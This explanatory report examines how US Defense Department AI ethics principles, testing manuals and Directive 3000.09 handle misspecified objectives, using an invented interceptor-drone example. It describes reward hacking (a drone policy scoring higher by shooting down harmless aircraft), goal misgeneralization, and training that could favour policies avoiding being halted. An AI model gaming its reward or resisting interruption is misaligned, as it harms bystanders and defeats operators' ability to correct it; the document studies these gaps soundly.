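# How defense AI policy separates ethical principles from engineering reliability requirements

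## What do ethical principles, test and evaluation, and a misspecified objective mean?

Defense ministries govern military artificial intelligence through written ethical principles and engineering rules. The principles cover matters such as who answers for a machine's actions and whether people can switch it off. The engineering rules cover how to write down what a system must do and how to test whether it does so. In the United States, both come from the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which current official texts also call the Department of War. It adopted five AI principles in February 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), and it maintains directives, manuals and guidebooks on autonomous weapons and AI testing.

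Much defense AI uses machine learning, in which a model learns a procedure from examples or repeated trials, guided by a numerical score, instead of developers writing the procedure out. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and it can be a poor one. A *misspecified objective* is a goal, reward or requirement that a system can meet without producing what the people who wrote it wanted. *Misaligned behavior* is the broader term for a system pursuing something other than what its developers or operators intend, whether because of a misspecified objective or because of what it learned in training. Such a system may have working sensors, software that runs and excellent test scores, so it is unclear whether the ethics texts or the engineering texts cover it.

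Autonomy is distinct from AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes autonomy as handing a task over to a machine, and AI as one way to do the task. The department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.

### How binding each document is

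The Pentagon sorts its policy documents by who signs them and what they may contain. The Department of War's current rules, *DoW Instruction 5025.01* (2026), recognize five types of official "issuance". Directives, instructions and manuals are the relevant types here. The other two are directive-type memorandums, which are stopgaps with a two-year life, and administrative instructions, which mostly concern the running of headquarters offices. Guidebooks and memorandums in which the Secretary personally sets policy fall outside the five types.

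| Document | Who approves it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary's policy memorandum | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Policy, outside the usual drafting process |
| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, apart from some organizational charters | Policy, responsibilities and delegated authority, with no procedures |
| Instruction | A principal staff assistant, such as an under secretary | Policy and responsibilities in that official's field, sometimes with general procedures |
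| Manual | A principal staff assistant, that official's principal deputy, or certain other Senate-confirmed officials | Detailed procedures for carrying out a directive or instruction |
| Guidebook | No approval level in the issuance rules | Advice on method |

A directive outranks a manual in that a more senior person signs it and a manual exists to carry out policy from above, but a program manager has to obey both. For operational testing, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets policy and responsibilities for all kinds of systems, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies that policy to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both have been in effect since 9 December 2024. Many of the manual's sentences use the word "must", but the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who approved the manual, can grant exceptions for programs on that office's oversight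 list.

The Pentagon's five ethical principles are binding. They rest on a memorandum that the Secretary of Defense signed on 21 February 2020, and under the 2026 rules a memorandum in which the Secretary establishes policy is policy, even though it is not an issuance. But the principles lack detail. "Governable", for instance, means among other things that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the principle includes no threshold, test or deadline. People lower in the department have to supply those. The Department of Defense manual helps by requiring test planners to document how a system fits the five principles, but how to measure that fit is unsettled. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the principles have no well-established numerical metrics.

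Guidebooks are advisory. Sara Jordan and David Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses presented the AI guidebook to testers in a webinar. In their slides, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), they explain that instructions and manuals cover *what* the Pentagon requires, while guidebooks cover *how* to do it. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook leaves out organizational roles and responsibilities because it "is not a directive". A program manager who disregards a guidebook's advice may be unwise, but has not violated an issuance. A guidebook also cannot assign a task to anyone, however well it explains how to do it.

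### Verification, validation and the two stages of testing

Engineers check a system in two ways. *Verification* compares the system with its requirements, which are written statements of what the system must do. NASA describes product verification as proof that a product conforms to its requirements. *Validation* compares the system with what its users need in the setting where they will use it. *System Verification And Validation*, a reference page from the engineering society IEEE, contrasts building the system correctly with building the correct system.

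Checking a system against its requirements and checking it against its users' needs tend to give the same result when the requirements are right. When a requirement is wrong, a system can meet it fully and still fail its users, and only the check against their needs can show that the requirement was the mistake. The Department of Defense warns testers that requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete or impossible to test.

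"Validation" has two other meanings in the same official literature. In simulation, validating a model means establishing how accurately it represents the real world for a particular use, and the glossary of the Department of Defense guidebook on AI uses this sense. In machine learning, a validation dataset is used to tune the model and, under the Department of Defense manual, comes from the same population as the training data. Good validation results may therefore show only that the model scores well on new examples by the same measure used in training, which can happen even if that measure is wrong.

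*Test and evaluation*, or T&E, is the military process for measuring a system's performance. According to the textbook *Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, developmental T&E focuses on technical achievement, while operational T&E focuses on whether the system is effective and suitable. Roughly, developmental testers find out whether a drone flies as fast as specified, and operational testers find out whether a unit can defend a base with it under realistic conditions. Verification corresponds loosely to developmental T&E, and validation to operational T&E. The results of both stages contribute to *assurance*, the argument and evidence that people can rely on a system for a stated use.

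Under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.89, on testing, developmental testers should start work while others are still developing the requirements, so that they can help make the key technical ones measurable, testable and achievable. The department acknowledges in its autonomy guidebook that this early involvement has often been minimal for traditional systems. A requirement can also meet all three criteria and still be wrong. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system may not track its performance in operations.

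### An invented example: interceptor drones over a base

The trouble is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a model makes a sequence of choices and a *reward function* scores the attempt. There is no list of correct choices to learn from. Training adjusts the model's *policy*, its rule for what to do in each situation, toward whatever earns a higher score. The Department of Defense lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the technique's uses.

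This example and its numbers are invented. Engineers are developing interceptor drones to defend the airspace around a base. They train the drones in simulation with a reward of +1 for each object destroyed in the defended zone and −0.1 for each interceptor fired, to discourage wasting ammunition. In one simulated raid, ten attackers and four harmless aircraft enter the zone. Training has produced two candidate policies.

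Policy A destroys nine attackers with 12 shots. One attacker gets through, and the policy shoots down none of the four harmless aircraft. Policy A's score is 9 − (0.1 × 12) = 7.8.

Policy B destroys all 14 objects with 18 shots. Its score is 14 − (0.1 × 18) = 12.2.

Training selects B by a wide margin. Any base commander would presumably prefer A, even though it lets some threats through, to a system that shoots down four harmless aircraft. The Pentagon would call each of those four shootdowns an *unintended engagement*, a use of force against something that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

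Adjusting the penalty for each interceptor would not fix the reward, because the reward would still not distinguish an attacker from a harmless aircraft. Suppose the penalty is *c* instead of 0.1. Policy A then scores 9 − 12*c* and Policy B scores 14 − 18*c*, so A overtakes B only when *c* exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. But at that penalty both policies score about −1, and a fleet that never fires scores 0. As the penalty rises, the reward therefore favors never firing before it favors Policy A over Policy B.

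The obvious repair is to pay only for attackers. That turns out not to be enough either, as the second row below shows (the charge of 0.1 per interceptor stays throughout):

| Reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for any object destroyed | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| +1 for an attacker, nothing for a harmless aircraft | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| +1 for an attacker, −0.11 for a harmless aircraft | 7.8 | 7.76 |
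| +1 for an attacker, −10 for a harmless aircraft | 7.8 | −31.8 |

If the objective gives harmless aircraft no value, B still scores higher, because stopping the tenth attacker adds more than the six extra interceptors subtract, and destroying the four harmless aircraft subtracts nothing. The objective therefore needs a penalty for destroying harmless aircraft. The third row shows that a penalty as small as 0.11 per aircraft puts the two policies in the right order. But the right order on one raid proves little, because at that penalty, ignoring ammunition, destroying nine harmless aircraft to stop one attacker would still raise the score. Choosing the real figure means deciding how much risk to bystanders is acceptable in defending a base, and that decision should not be left to whoever writes the training code.

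The requirement in this example, also invented, is that the system shall destroy at least 90 percent of objects entering the zone and fire no more than 1.5 interceptors per object destroyed. Policy B passes, destroying 100 percent at 1.29 interceptors each, while Policy A fails because it destroys only 9 of 14 objects, or 64 percent. The testers therefore approve the worse system and reject the better one, even though they carried out verification correctly. The mistake should be found during validation, when somebody compares Policy B's behavior with what the base needs and sees that it shot down four harmless aircraft. But this depends on realistic test conditions, because a range where only attackers fly has no harmless aircraft to hit.

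Verification can sometimes catch a misspecified objective. People first turn what the commander wants into a requirement, then turn the requirement into a reward for training the drones. If the requirement had been to spare harmless aircraft and the engineers had still written a reward that counted every object, an adequate verification test would have caught Policy B. A misspecified objective passes verification when the requirement contains the same mistake as the reward or doesn't address the issue.

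### Three faults that look alike from the ground

Suppose the base deploys its drones and an interceptor destroys a medical helicopter crossing the zone. Any of three different faults could be to blame, and the wreckage would not show which.

The written objective may have been wrong, as in the case just worked through, where destroying the helicopter earned a point. Nothing malfunctioned, and more training on the same reward would only have made the fleet better at it. Policy B is also an instance of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training or test measure without doing the intended task. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook attributes reward hacking to an imperfection in how the reward function and the state space (the set of situations the model can represent) capture the real world. The state space matters because if the simulator had recorded every aircraft as "object",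 no reward could have distinguished between them.

Alternatively, the engineers may have specified the right objective, but the system learned a different one. Suppose they had included a heavy penalty for shooting harmless aircraft, but in every simulated raid the attackers flew low and fast while everything harmless flew high and slow. "Shoot attackers" and "shoot whatever is low and fast" would then earn identical scores in training. The helicopter, which is harmless but flies low and fast, is the first case in which the two rules lead to different actions. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The nearest entry in the Department of Defense glossary is "overfitting", in which a model mistakes random noise or an accidental correlation for a real pattern. The match is only partial, because overfitting usually suggests a model that performs poorly on new inputs, whereas this fleet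 would track and hit its target very well.

A system can also fail while working toward the right objective. Glare can wash out a camera, a jammer can cut the data link, or an input that differs very slightly from those in training can flip the output from "helicopter" to "attack drone". The Department of Defense calls that last weakness brittleness, and because of it asks testers to measure worst-case as well as average performance. Reliability engineers are familiar with these failures, and the term *misaligned behavior* does not include them.

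One way to tell the faults apart is to replay the engagement and compute the reward. If the score rose when the helicopter fell, the objective was wrong. If the score dropped, the reward was right in this case, and investigators would have to find out when the drones attack such helicopters. Attacking every one in clear air with all systems working points to a wrongly learned goal. Attacking only under glare, jamming or some other stress points to a breakdown. These two faults can be hard to distinguish in practice, because a trained model has no line of code that states its goal, and it can produce a good outcome by following a bad rule. The Department of Defense advises programs to contract for instruments inside the decision-making software, because extrapolating from a test to other conditions depends on whether the system made its decisions for the right reasons.

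Each fault needs a different repair. Engineers may have to rewrite the reward, widen the range of training raids, or harden the sensors and software. A defense program that mistakes one fault for another can spend money making things worse. For example, better sensors on a fleet running Policy B would let it shoot down harmless aircraft in fog.

In the United States, an autonomous weapon may go through three separate processes before it reaches a unit. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes them by what each must determine. In the legal weapons review, which has been policy since 1974, lawyers determine whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. In the senior review under Directive 3000.09, top officials determine whether the system satisfies policy requirements, once before development and again before fielding. Test and evaluation establishes the system's actual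 capabilities and limits. The engineers who trained the interceptors took the objective from the requirement, and whoever wrote the requirement may have assumed an empty sky. This raises the question of who is responsible for noticing that the reward was wrong.

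## Why did the Pentagon list reliability and control as ethical principles?

Two of the Pentagon's five ethical principles come close to covering drones that shoot down harmless aircraft. "Reliable" calls for testing and assurance, and "governable" calls for a way to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both resemble engineering requirements, while the other three are norms of conduct about taking responsibility, limiting bias, and understanding the tools you use. The list came from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee that the Pentagon asked in July 2018 to propose ethics principles for AI. The board's *AI Principles* (2019) was not binding, and the Pentagon decided what to adopt.

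### The board's reasons

The board argues from the history of engineering. People built bridges and handled dangerous materials long before civil and chemical engineering were formal disciplines, and many accidents followed. According to the board, those professions developed an ethical culture by holding their members to "obligations of technical excellence". On this view, fielding a poorly tested AI system is an ethical failing, just as opening a poorly designed bridge is.

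In a longer document supporting the recommendations, also called the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the board adds that the Pentagon had been doing ethics of this kind for decades through its commitment to testing, though "perhaps not explicitly labeled" as such. Its main example is the Navy's nuclear-powered fleet, which had operated for more than 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board wanted AI developers to adopt that safety culture. The precedent is a little awkward because engineers can say fairly precisely what a safe reactor does, whereas specifying what a system like the interceptor drones should do is a large part of the problem.

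The board gives a better reason when it discusses responsibility. It compares a commander's decision to use an AI system to consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander who launches the drones without knowing how they behave meets only the first two conditions. The responsibility principle therefore depends on the reliability principle, because somebody has to test the system before anybody can properly answer for using it.

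The assignment probably mattered too, because the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy had already grouped "military ethics and AI safety" as one of its five pillars. Civilian lists also combined the two. A Harvard survey that the board cites found that safety and human control were both common themes in published AI principles.

### What the board made of unintended behavior

The Defense Innovation Board did mention misspecified goals under "reliable", where it asks for objective measures of performance that take into account bad behavior that may emerge. One of its examples is "mis-specifying a goal or value-function". (A value function is roughly a system's estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to.) So in 2019 the board treated the drones' fault as a matter for testing. But it did not explain how testers could find a wrong goal when their measure may contain the same mistake, and none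 of its twelve recommendations assigns this job to anyone. It also lists misspecification among the things a system might do, which is odd, because people usually misspecify the goal and the system pursues it.

Under "responsible", the board borrowed from older safety practice. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices cross a threshold, and the board suggested military counterparts, such as limits on how much force a system may use. It was especially worried that two opposing AI systems might escalate a clash too quickly for any human to find a way out of it.

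Under "governable", the board assumes that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways, and draws on AI safety research, particularly work on *safe interruptibility*. If an operator keeps halting a drone during training before it can finish its run, the drone loses reward each time, so training may come to favor policies that avoid being halted. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work, which the board cites, showed that some learning systems can still reach the best policy, as measured by reward, despite interruptions. A fleet could therefore be safely interruptible and still run Policy B, the one that destroyed all four harmless aircraft.

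The board also cites a 2018 article by researchers at the AI company DeepMind that divides AI safety into "Specification, Robustness, and Assurance". Specification means making a system's objective match what its designers want. The board's wording of the "reliable" principle calls for robustness and assurance but not specification.

The board did not call for every AI system to have a complete off switch. The military already uses weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and the board thought a stricter rule for AI could restrict the department too much. In the same footnote, it called fears of AI systems evolving to disobey commands "not unreasonable".

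### What the Pentagon changed in February 2020

The final list has nearly the same five headings as the board's, and the trade outlet GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* described the two lists as "just about identical." But the text in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) differs from the board's in ways that matter for misaligned behavior.

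| | Board's proposal, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable: what to test | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security and effectiveness" |
| Reliable: within what limits | an explicit "domain of use" | explicit "uses" |
| Governable: what to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Governable: what triggers a shutdown | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |
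| Governable: who or what shuts it down | "human or automated" | Unspecified |

Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" was the most consequential change. A robust system keeps performing when conditions change, so the board's wording directs testers toward glare, jamming and unfamiliar inputs. Effectiveness is the traditional concern of operational testing, and a tester who takes it seriously might ask whether a base is better off with Policy B. The new wording therefore gives testers more room to catch a wrong objective, but it drops the explicit requirement that a system keep working under stress.

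"Domain of use" could include conditions such as weather, terrain and other aircraft, while "uses" suggests a job, such as air defense, which a program can define without describing those conditions. The changes to "governable" mostly broaden it, since "unintended consequences" covers more than harm or disruption, but they also remove the board's explicit concern with escalation.

The department also replaced "should" with "will" throughout, which makes the principles sound firmer, but other changes softened them. The board's version said people should remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, and the department removed that word. The department also promised steps to "minimize" unintended bias, rather than "avoid" it as the board wanted.

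### What would show a breach

If nobody recorded who approved the drones' requirement, or a unit received the drones without training, that would be evidence of a breach of the *Responsible* principle. An auditor can check either with a yes-or-no question. There is no fixed standard for whether someone's judgment was "appropriate". American diplomats defended that looseness in 2016, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon.

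To check the "equitable" principle, investigators would compare error rates between groups of people. The Defense Innovation Board gives the example of an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it favored men. The tool had apparently learned to do so from ten years of applications, mostly from men. A program could set a maximum gap between groups and test whether its system stays within that limit. However, the adopted principle commits the Pentagon only to "deliberate steps", so a program that tried hard and still had a large gap might not have breached it. The board also wanted some bias, for instance toward hitting combatants rather than civilians.

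The *traceable* principle is largely about records, so a checklist works reasonably well for it. Undocumented training data or an undocumented reward function would be a breach. The principle also requires "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. The Pentagon could test its operators on that, but it would first have to decide who is relevant and how much they need to know. A program can meet all these requirements with a bad reward function that is fully documented, though the documents would help investigators find the mistake afterward.

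Of the principles, *reliable* is the best suited to numbers. In a 2022 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Emelia Probasco imagines software that must recognize mobile missile launchers 99.99 percent of the time. If its performance drifts to 98 percent, it misses 200 launchers in every 10,000 instead of one. A test result below the required figure would show a breach, as would using the software for an undefined job. But someone has to set the required figure, and Policy B comfortably met one that counted harmless aircraft as targets.

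Testers can measure part of the "governable" principle. They could order a hundred drones to break off, with and without jamming, and count how many obey within two seconds. The ability to detect "unintended behavior" is much harder to measure, because software can flag a departure only from an intention that somebody has written down. A monitor built on the drones' flawed requirement would log 14 successes. An officer watching the sky would recognize the mistake, but probably only after the drones had brought down the first harmless aircraft.

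The two engineering principles are thus easier to score than "responsible", but the scores inherit any mistake in the requirement.

### Attempts to make the principles testable

In an appendix to the Defense Innovation Board's supporting document, the research organization MITRE reported in 2019 that standard software tools could handle much of the verification of AI systems but could not validate learned models. Validation might have exposed Policy B.

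The job went first to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which then led the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Its test team was setting testing requirements for what the JAIC called "safe and ethical development", to make unintended consequences less likely. Jane Pinelis, who ran testing there, told FedScoop in 2020 that the center had tried to build ethics "into every piece" of its testing (*How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*). She added that few of the center's programs were mature enough to go through every type of test.

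At an event that August, Pinelis described ethical requirements as "very qualitative" and said testers had to turn them into something objective and quantifiable for each product (Nextgov, *JAIC to expand ethics team*, 2020). She also expected the Pentagon to hold off on more ambitious uses of AI until it had worked out how.

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles in a memorandum of 26 May (Department of Defense, 2021) and applied them to all of the department's AI, from business software to weapons. She set out six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out. One calls for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. User feedback could expose a wrong objective, since a base commander might well complain about the helicopters. Confidence measures would help less, because Policy B's confidence score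 for having found an object to destroy could be very high.

Under another tenet, "Requirements Validation", officials are to incorporate responsible AI into the requirements for AI systems, including those that the military's joint requirements council approves. Somebody could notice at this stage that the drones' requirement counts every aircraft as a target. But despite its name, the tenet only covers adding ethical content to a requirement, not checking whether the requirement describes what the base needs.

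Hicks gave officials 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish a plan. She signed the result, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022, about eight months late. The Pathway divided the work into "lines of effort" and assigned them to particular offices. By then the JAIC had become part of a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO (2022) called the Pathway the department's "overarching guidance" on responsible AI in a September fact sheet.

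The search for numbers had little success. The CDAO's July 2022 fact sheet, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation*, warned programs not to expect "magic 'RAI' numbers" on which to base requirements. Pinelis, who had wanted quantities two years earlier, was now the office's chief of AI assurance. Each program would build an assurance case, using several kinds of evidence to argue that it had reduced its ethical risks, rather than meet a single pass mark. The same fact sheet tells programs to treat responsible AI "just like performance, reliability, and safety requirements". That is hard to do without a number, although safety engineers also use assurance cases.

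In November 2023 the CDAO released its Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary online process that guides a project from design through use in the field. A team writes down its concerns about its system, then works out how to address, test and monitor them. This could catch a misspecified objective if someone on the team thought of the problem. A team that had assumed no other aircraft would be flying would probably not list medical helicopters among its concerns.

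### Were the terms too loose?

Probasco argued in the CSET paper that the principles gave engineers too little guidance. The "reliable" principle combines safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers have to verify separately. Protecting a drone from hackers, for example, is a different job from deciding what it should do when it loses its data link. The principle also omits what engineers usually mean by reliability, which is consistent performance over time. She noted that robustness was missing too. The board had included it, but the Pentagon removed it.

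She proposed borrowing most of the vocabulary from a draft framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The engineering principles would become ordinary engineering terms, with "safe" and "accuracy" replacing "governable". The Pentagon would keep "responsible" and "traceable" because they reflect how a military assigns command and trains its people.

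Tighter terms would make tests clearer, but they would not necessarily reveal a wrong objective. NIST used a definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required", which Policy B did. NIST grouped reliability with related properties under the heading "valid and reliable", and validity comes closer to the problem. Probasco recommended adopting accuracy, reliability and robustness from that group, but did not list validity as a separate term.

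The closest the Pentagon came to an answer was the CDAO's July fact sheet, which predates her paper. The office accepted that the principles alone "are not enough", but argued that they depend on one another in practice, so testers cannot separate responsible AI from effectiveness, safety or cybersecurity. That is a reasonable argument for considering the properties together when judging a whole system, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to write a separate test for each.

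### Could an ethics body stop a program?

The Defense Innovation Board had recommended a senior steering committee, reporting to the Deputy Secretary, to ensure that AI projects were consistent with the principles. Hicks's 2021 memorandum for the Department of Defense set up a weaker body, a working council of colonels, Navy captains and civilians of equal grade, to provide "input and coordination". The JAIC's director was to develop responsible AI practice across the department, assess it and report on it. The memorandum gave neither the council nor the director the power to block a contract, withhold money or refuse approval.

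The staff also did not present themselves as gatekeepers. "Ethics is not meant to be an obstacle," Alka Patel, the JAIC's head of AI ethics policy, told FedScoop. Some council members came from offices with their own powers, including the General Counsel and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. An ethics adviser who found the flaw in the drones' reward would have had to persuade one of those offices, or whoever was in charge of the program, to act on it. The board's supporting document says the Pentagon should not use a system if its full deployment may lead to unintended harm, but does not specify who would decide.

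### What remains in force in late 2026

The five principles still appear to be in force. The Department of Defense's 2020 announcement now carries a banner saying that it is part of a "historical collection" and may be outdated, but archiving the announcement does not repeal the policy. The 2024 testing manual still relies on the principles, and Directive 3000.09, as reissued in 2023, requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them. However, they are easier to replace than a directive because they are based on a Secretary's memorandum, and a later Secretary can sign a new one. In January 2026, a later Secretary signed an AI strategy memorandum that gave "responsible AI" a new meaning.

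The Pathway's status is less clear. Its announcement, the CDAO's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), was still on the office's website in July 2026, but that is only weak evidence that anyone was still carrying out the plan. The 2023 directive also refers to the Pathway, so weapons programs have a firmer reason than most to consult it. Hicks's deadlines passed years ago, and her memorandum left the working council's future role to be decided in the Pathway. The toolkit was voluntary from the start, so programs could ignore it without breaking a rule. The CDAO still exists, though the Pentagon moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025.

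## What does the US autonomous weapons directive say about failures and intent?

The Department of Defense applies its ethical principles to weapons largely through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Deputy Secretary Hicks approved the current version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. Paragraph 1.2.f reproduces the five principles. The rest of the directive adds what they lack, including definitions, testing requirements and a review by senior officials.

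In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Secretary to update the directive and review it every year, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September. The Pentagon had not published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public rule. Congress may know more than the public, because the Secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

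### Who writes the requirements for the AI?

Under paragraph 2.3.c, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of autonomous weapons. For an interceptor drone, those elements would include the airframe, the battery and the data link. Under paragraphs 2.3.d and 2.8.b, the Under Secretary and the CDAO work together on testable requirements for implementing the ethical principles and the Responsible AI Pathway. Under paragraph 2.8.c, the CDAO also sets policy on defining and testing requirements, so that AI-enabled systems can be shown to follow the principles.

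The battery's requirements therefore come from engineering, and the AI's from ethics. The reward used to train the drones presumably counts as part of the AI, so anyone looking for the office responsible for it would end up at the CDAO. But it is hard to derive a penalty for shooting down a harmless aircraft from any of the five principles.

Even with this wording, someone may write ordinary engineering requirements for military AI. Paragraph 3.a(2) calls for tests of whether the AI is "robust according to design requirements", which implies that such requirements exist. The military services design the weapons (2.9.a), and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses military requirements (2.10.b). The research under secretary also oversees priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy (2.3.b). The invented requirement to destroy 90 percent of objects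 in the zone would probably come from the services and the Chairman, since it describes the whole weapon and fits neither side of the split.

The drafters may only have wanted to divide work between two offices. If so, the division matters less now that the CDAO reports to the research under secretary. But the directive doesn't assign anyone to compare a system's training objective with what its commander wants.

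### When is a system that works as designed a "failure"?

The glossary defines a failure as an actual or perceived "degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Several duties depend on this definition. The under secretary for research evaluates developmental testing to assess the risk of failures (2.3.e), the services must design weapons to minimize failures (2.9.b(1)), and senior officials check that the design does this (4.1.c(4)).

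Policy B, the drone policy that shot down all four harmless aircraft, performs as designed, because it was rewarded for every object it destroyed, but it does not perform as intended. Whether that makes it a failure depends on a small point of grammar.

On a narrow reading, a system fails only if it performs neither as intended nor as designed, just as "an inability to read or write" normally means being unable to do either. Policy B does one of the two, so it has not failed. On a broad reading, a system must perform both as intended and as designed, so Policy B has failed.

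Ordinary English slightly favors the narrow reading. The directive's purpose favors the broad one, because the aim stated on its opening page is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Excluding a fleet that shoots down harmless aircraft on every raid would be perverse. Still, a program office could defend the narrow reading in good faith.

The glossary's list of causes doesn't mention a wrong requirement or training objective. It includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, poor communications, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The list is not exhaustive, though, and two entries could be stretched to cover such a mistake. Writing a requirement that counts every aircraft as a target is a human error, and a helicopter in a zone that planners assumed was empty is an unanticipated situation. "Software coding errors" fits badly,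 since the code computed the reward exactly as written. A reviewer using the list would probably think of jammers and bugs long before the reward.

The term *unintended engagement* fits the problem much better, because its definition depends on what "commanders or operators did not intend" to target, regardless of the cause. The table applies the definitions to four versions of the drone example.

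| What went wrong | Failure, narrow reading | Failure, broad reading | Unintended engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare makes a camera mistake a helicopter for an attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The reward pays for any object destroyed (Policy B) | No | Yes | Yes |
| The reward is right, but the drones learn to shoot whatever is low and fast | Depends on whether the "design" includes what the drones learned | Yes | Yes |
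| The charge per interceptor is so high that the drones learn never to fire | No | Yes | No |

The consequence-based definition does not cover the case in the last row, because a fleet that lets every attacker through has not used force against anyone, even though its objective is badly misspecified.

The directive's glossary also connects the two terms by defining minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. Officials who have to *minimize* failures must therefore deal with Policy B's shootdowns on either reading. The ambiguity remains where officials have a different task. Paragraph 2.3.e, for example, only requires the research under secretary to *assess the risk* of failures. The directive also gives no figure for "acceptable", so someone still has to make the decision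 about bystanders that the drones' engineers avoided.

The phrase "did not intend" can also be hard to apply. Suppose the base commander had approved the requirement to destroy objects entering the zone, believing that only attackers would fly there. Commanders can intend less than the literal wording of the documents they approve, so this approval would not necessarily make every object an intended target. But someone defending the program could argue that it did, and an investigator would need evidence of what the commander meant apart from the requirement itself.

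### Would the senior review find the wrong objective?

The base's drones would probably be exempt from the senior review. Paragraph 1.2.d(2) exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people, while defending a staffed installation against time-critical or saturation attacks. A raid by ten aircraft would seem to qualify as such an attack. The program would still have to test the fleet and obtain a legal review, and paragraph 2.2.b calls for a record of why the exemption applies. The exempt class has a history of mistakes. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, pointed out that Patriot air defense launchers fired in error in 2003.

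If the Pentagon wanted the same drones to hunt enemy aircraft over a front line with no operator supervising them, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve the program before formal development. The policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman would have to approve it again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group including representatives of the CDAO, the operational testers and the General Counsel would support these officials.

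Paragraph 4.1.c lists seven things for these officials to verify before development. Under 4.1.c(2), the weapon must complete engagements within a time, an area and other parameters consistent with what commanders and operators intend, or else stop or request more input. Policy B could easily meet this requirement, since it shoots down harmless aircraft promptly and inside the zone.

Paragraph 4.1.c(3) is the most useful part of the directive for finding a misspecified objective. It requires officials to verify that the design and the concept of employment together account for "risks to non-targets", consistent with commander and operator intent, and gives "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what to consider. An official who applied it carefully would find that the drones get one point for destroying a harmless aircraft, the same as for destroying an attacker, and would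 be very unlikely to approve the system.

However, the criterion protects only non-targets, so the fleet that never fires would pass. Target selection logic is also only one example of what officials may consider. A program could instead rely on its concept of employment, perhaps by promising to keep friendly aircraft out of the area, without anyone necessarily examining the reward.

The timing of the approval is a bigger problem. For major programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of technology maturation. With machine learning, the selection logic that matters is the one the drones eventually learn, but when formal development begins, the engineers may not have finished training them or even settled the reward. The officials could approve a sound plan to shoot only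 attackers, and the engineers could then write a reward that gives the drones credit for shooting any object.

The second review, before fielding, would be the natural place to catch this, because by then officials could examine a trained system. But paragraph 4.1.d does not repeat the criterion on non-targets. Its nearest equivalents would catch Policy B only in some circumstances:

- Testing must assess performance under realistic conditions, consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement (4.1.d(3)(a)). This would expose Policy B if harmless aircraft flew in the tests.
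- A monitoring regime must identify changes in the environment, the data inputs or the system's use that could contribute to failures (4.1.d(2)). Policy B needs no such change to go wrong.
- Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct "unintended system behaviors" found during operations (4.1.d(3)(b)). This would limit the damage once somebody had noticed the shootdowns.

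Paragraph 4.1.d(1) also calls for a demonstration that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war when using the system. A careful reviewer could raise the four aircraft under this requirement, but the paragraph focuses on interfaces, doctrine and training, so the reviewer would already have to know about the problem.

Correcting a wrong objective may also require another review. Under paragraph 4.1.a, a variant needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions or targets take it substantially outside what officials approved. Retraining the drones with a new reward might meet that condition, though the better argument is that a fleet running Policy B was never what officials had approved.

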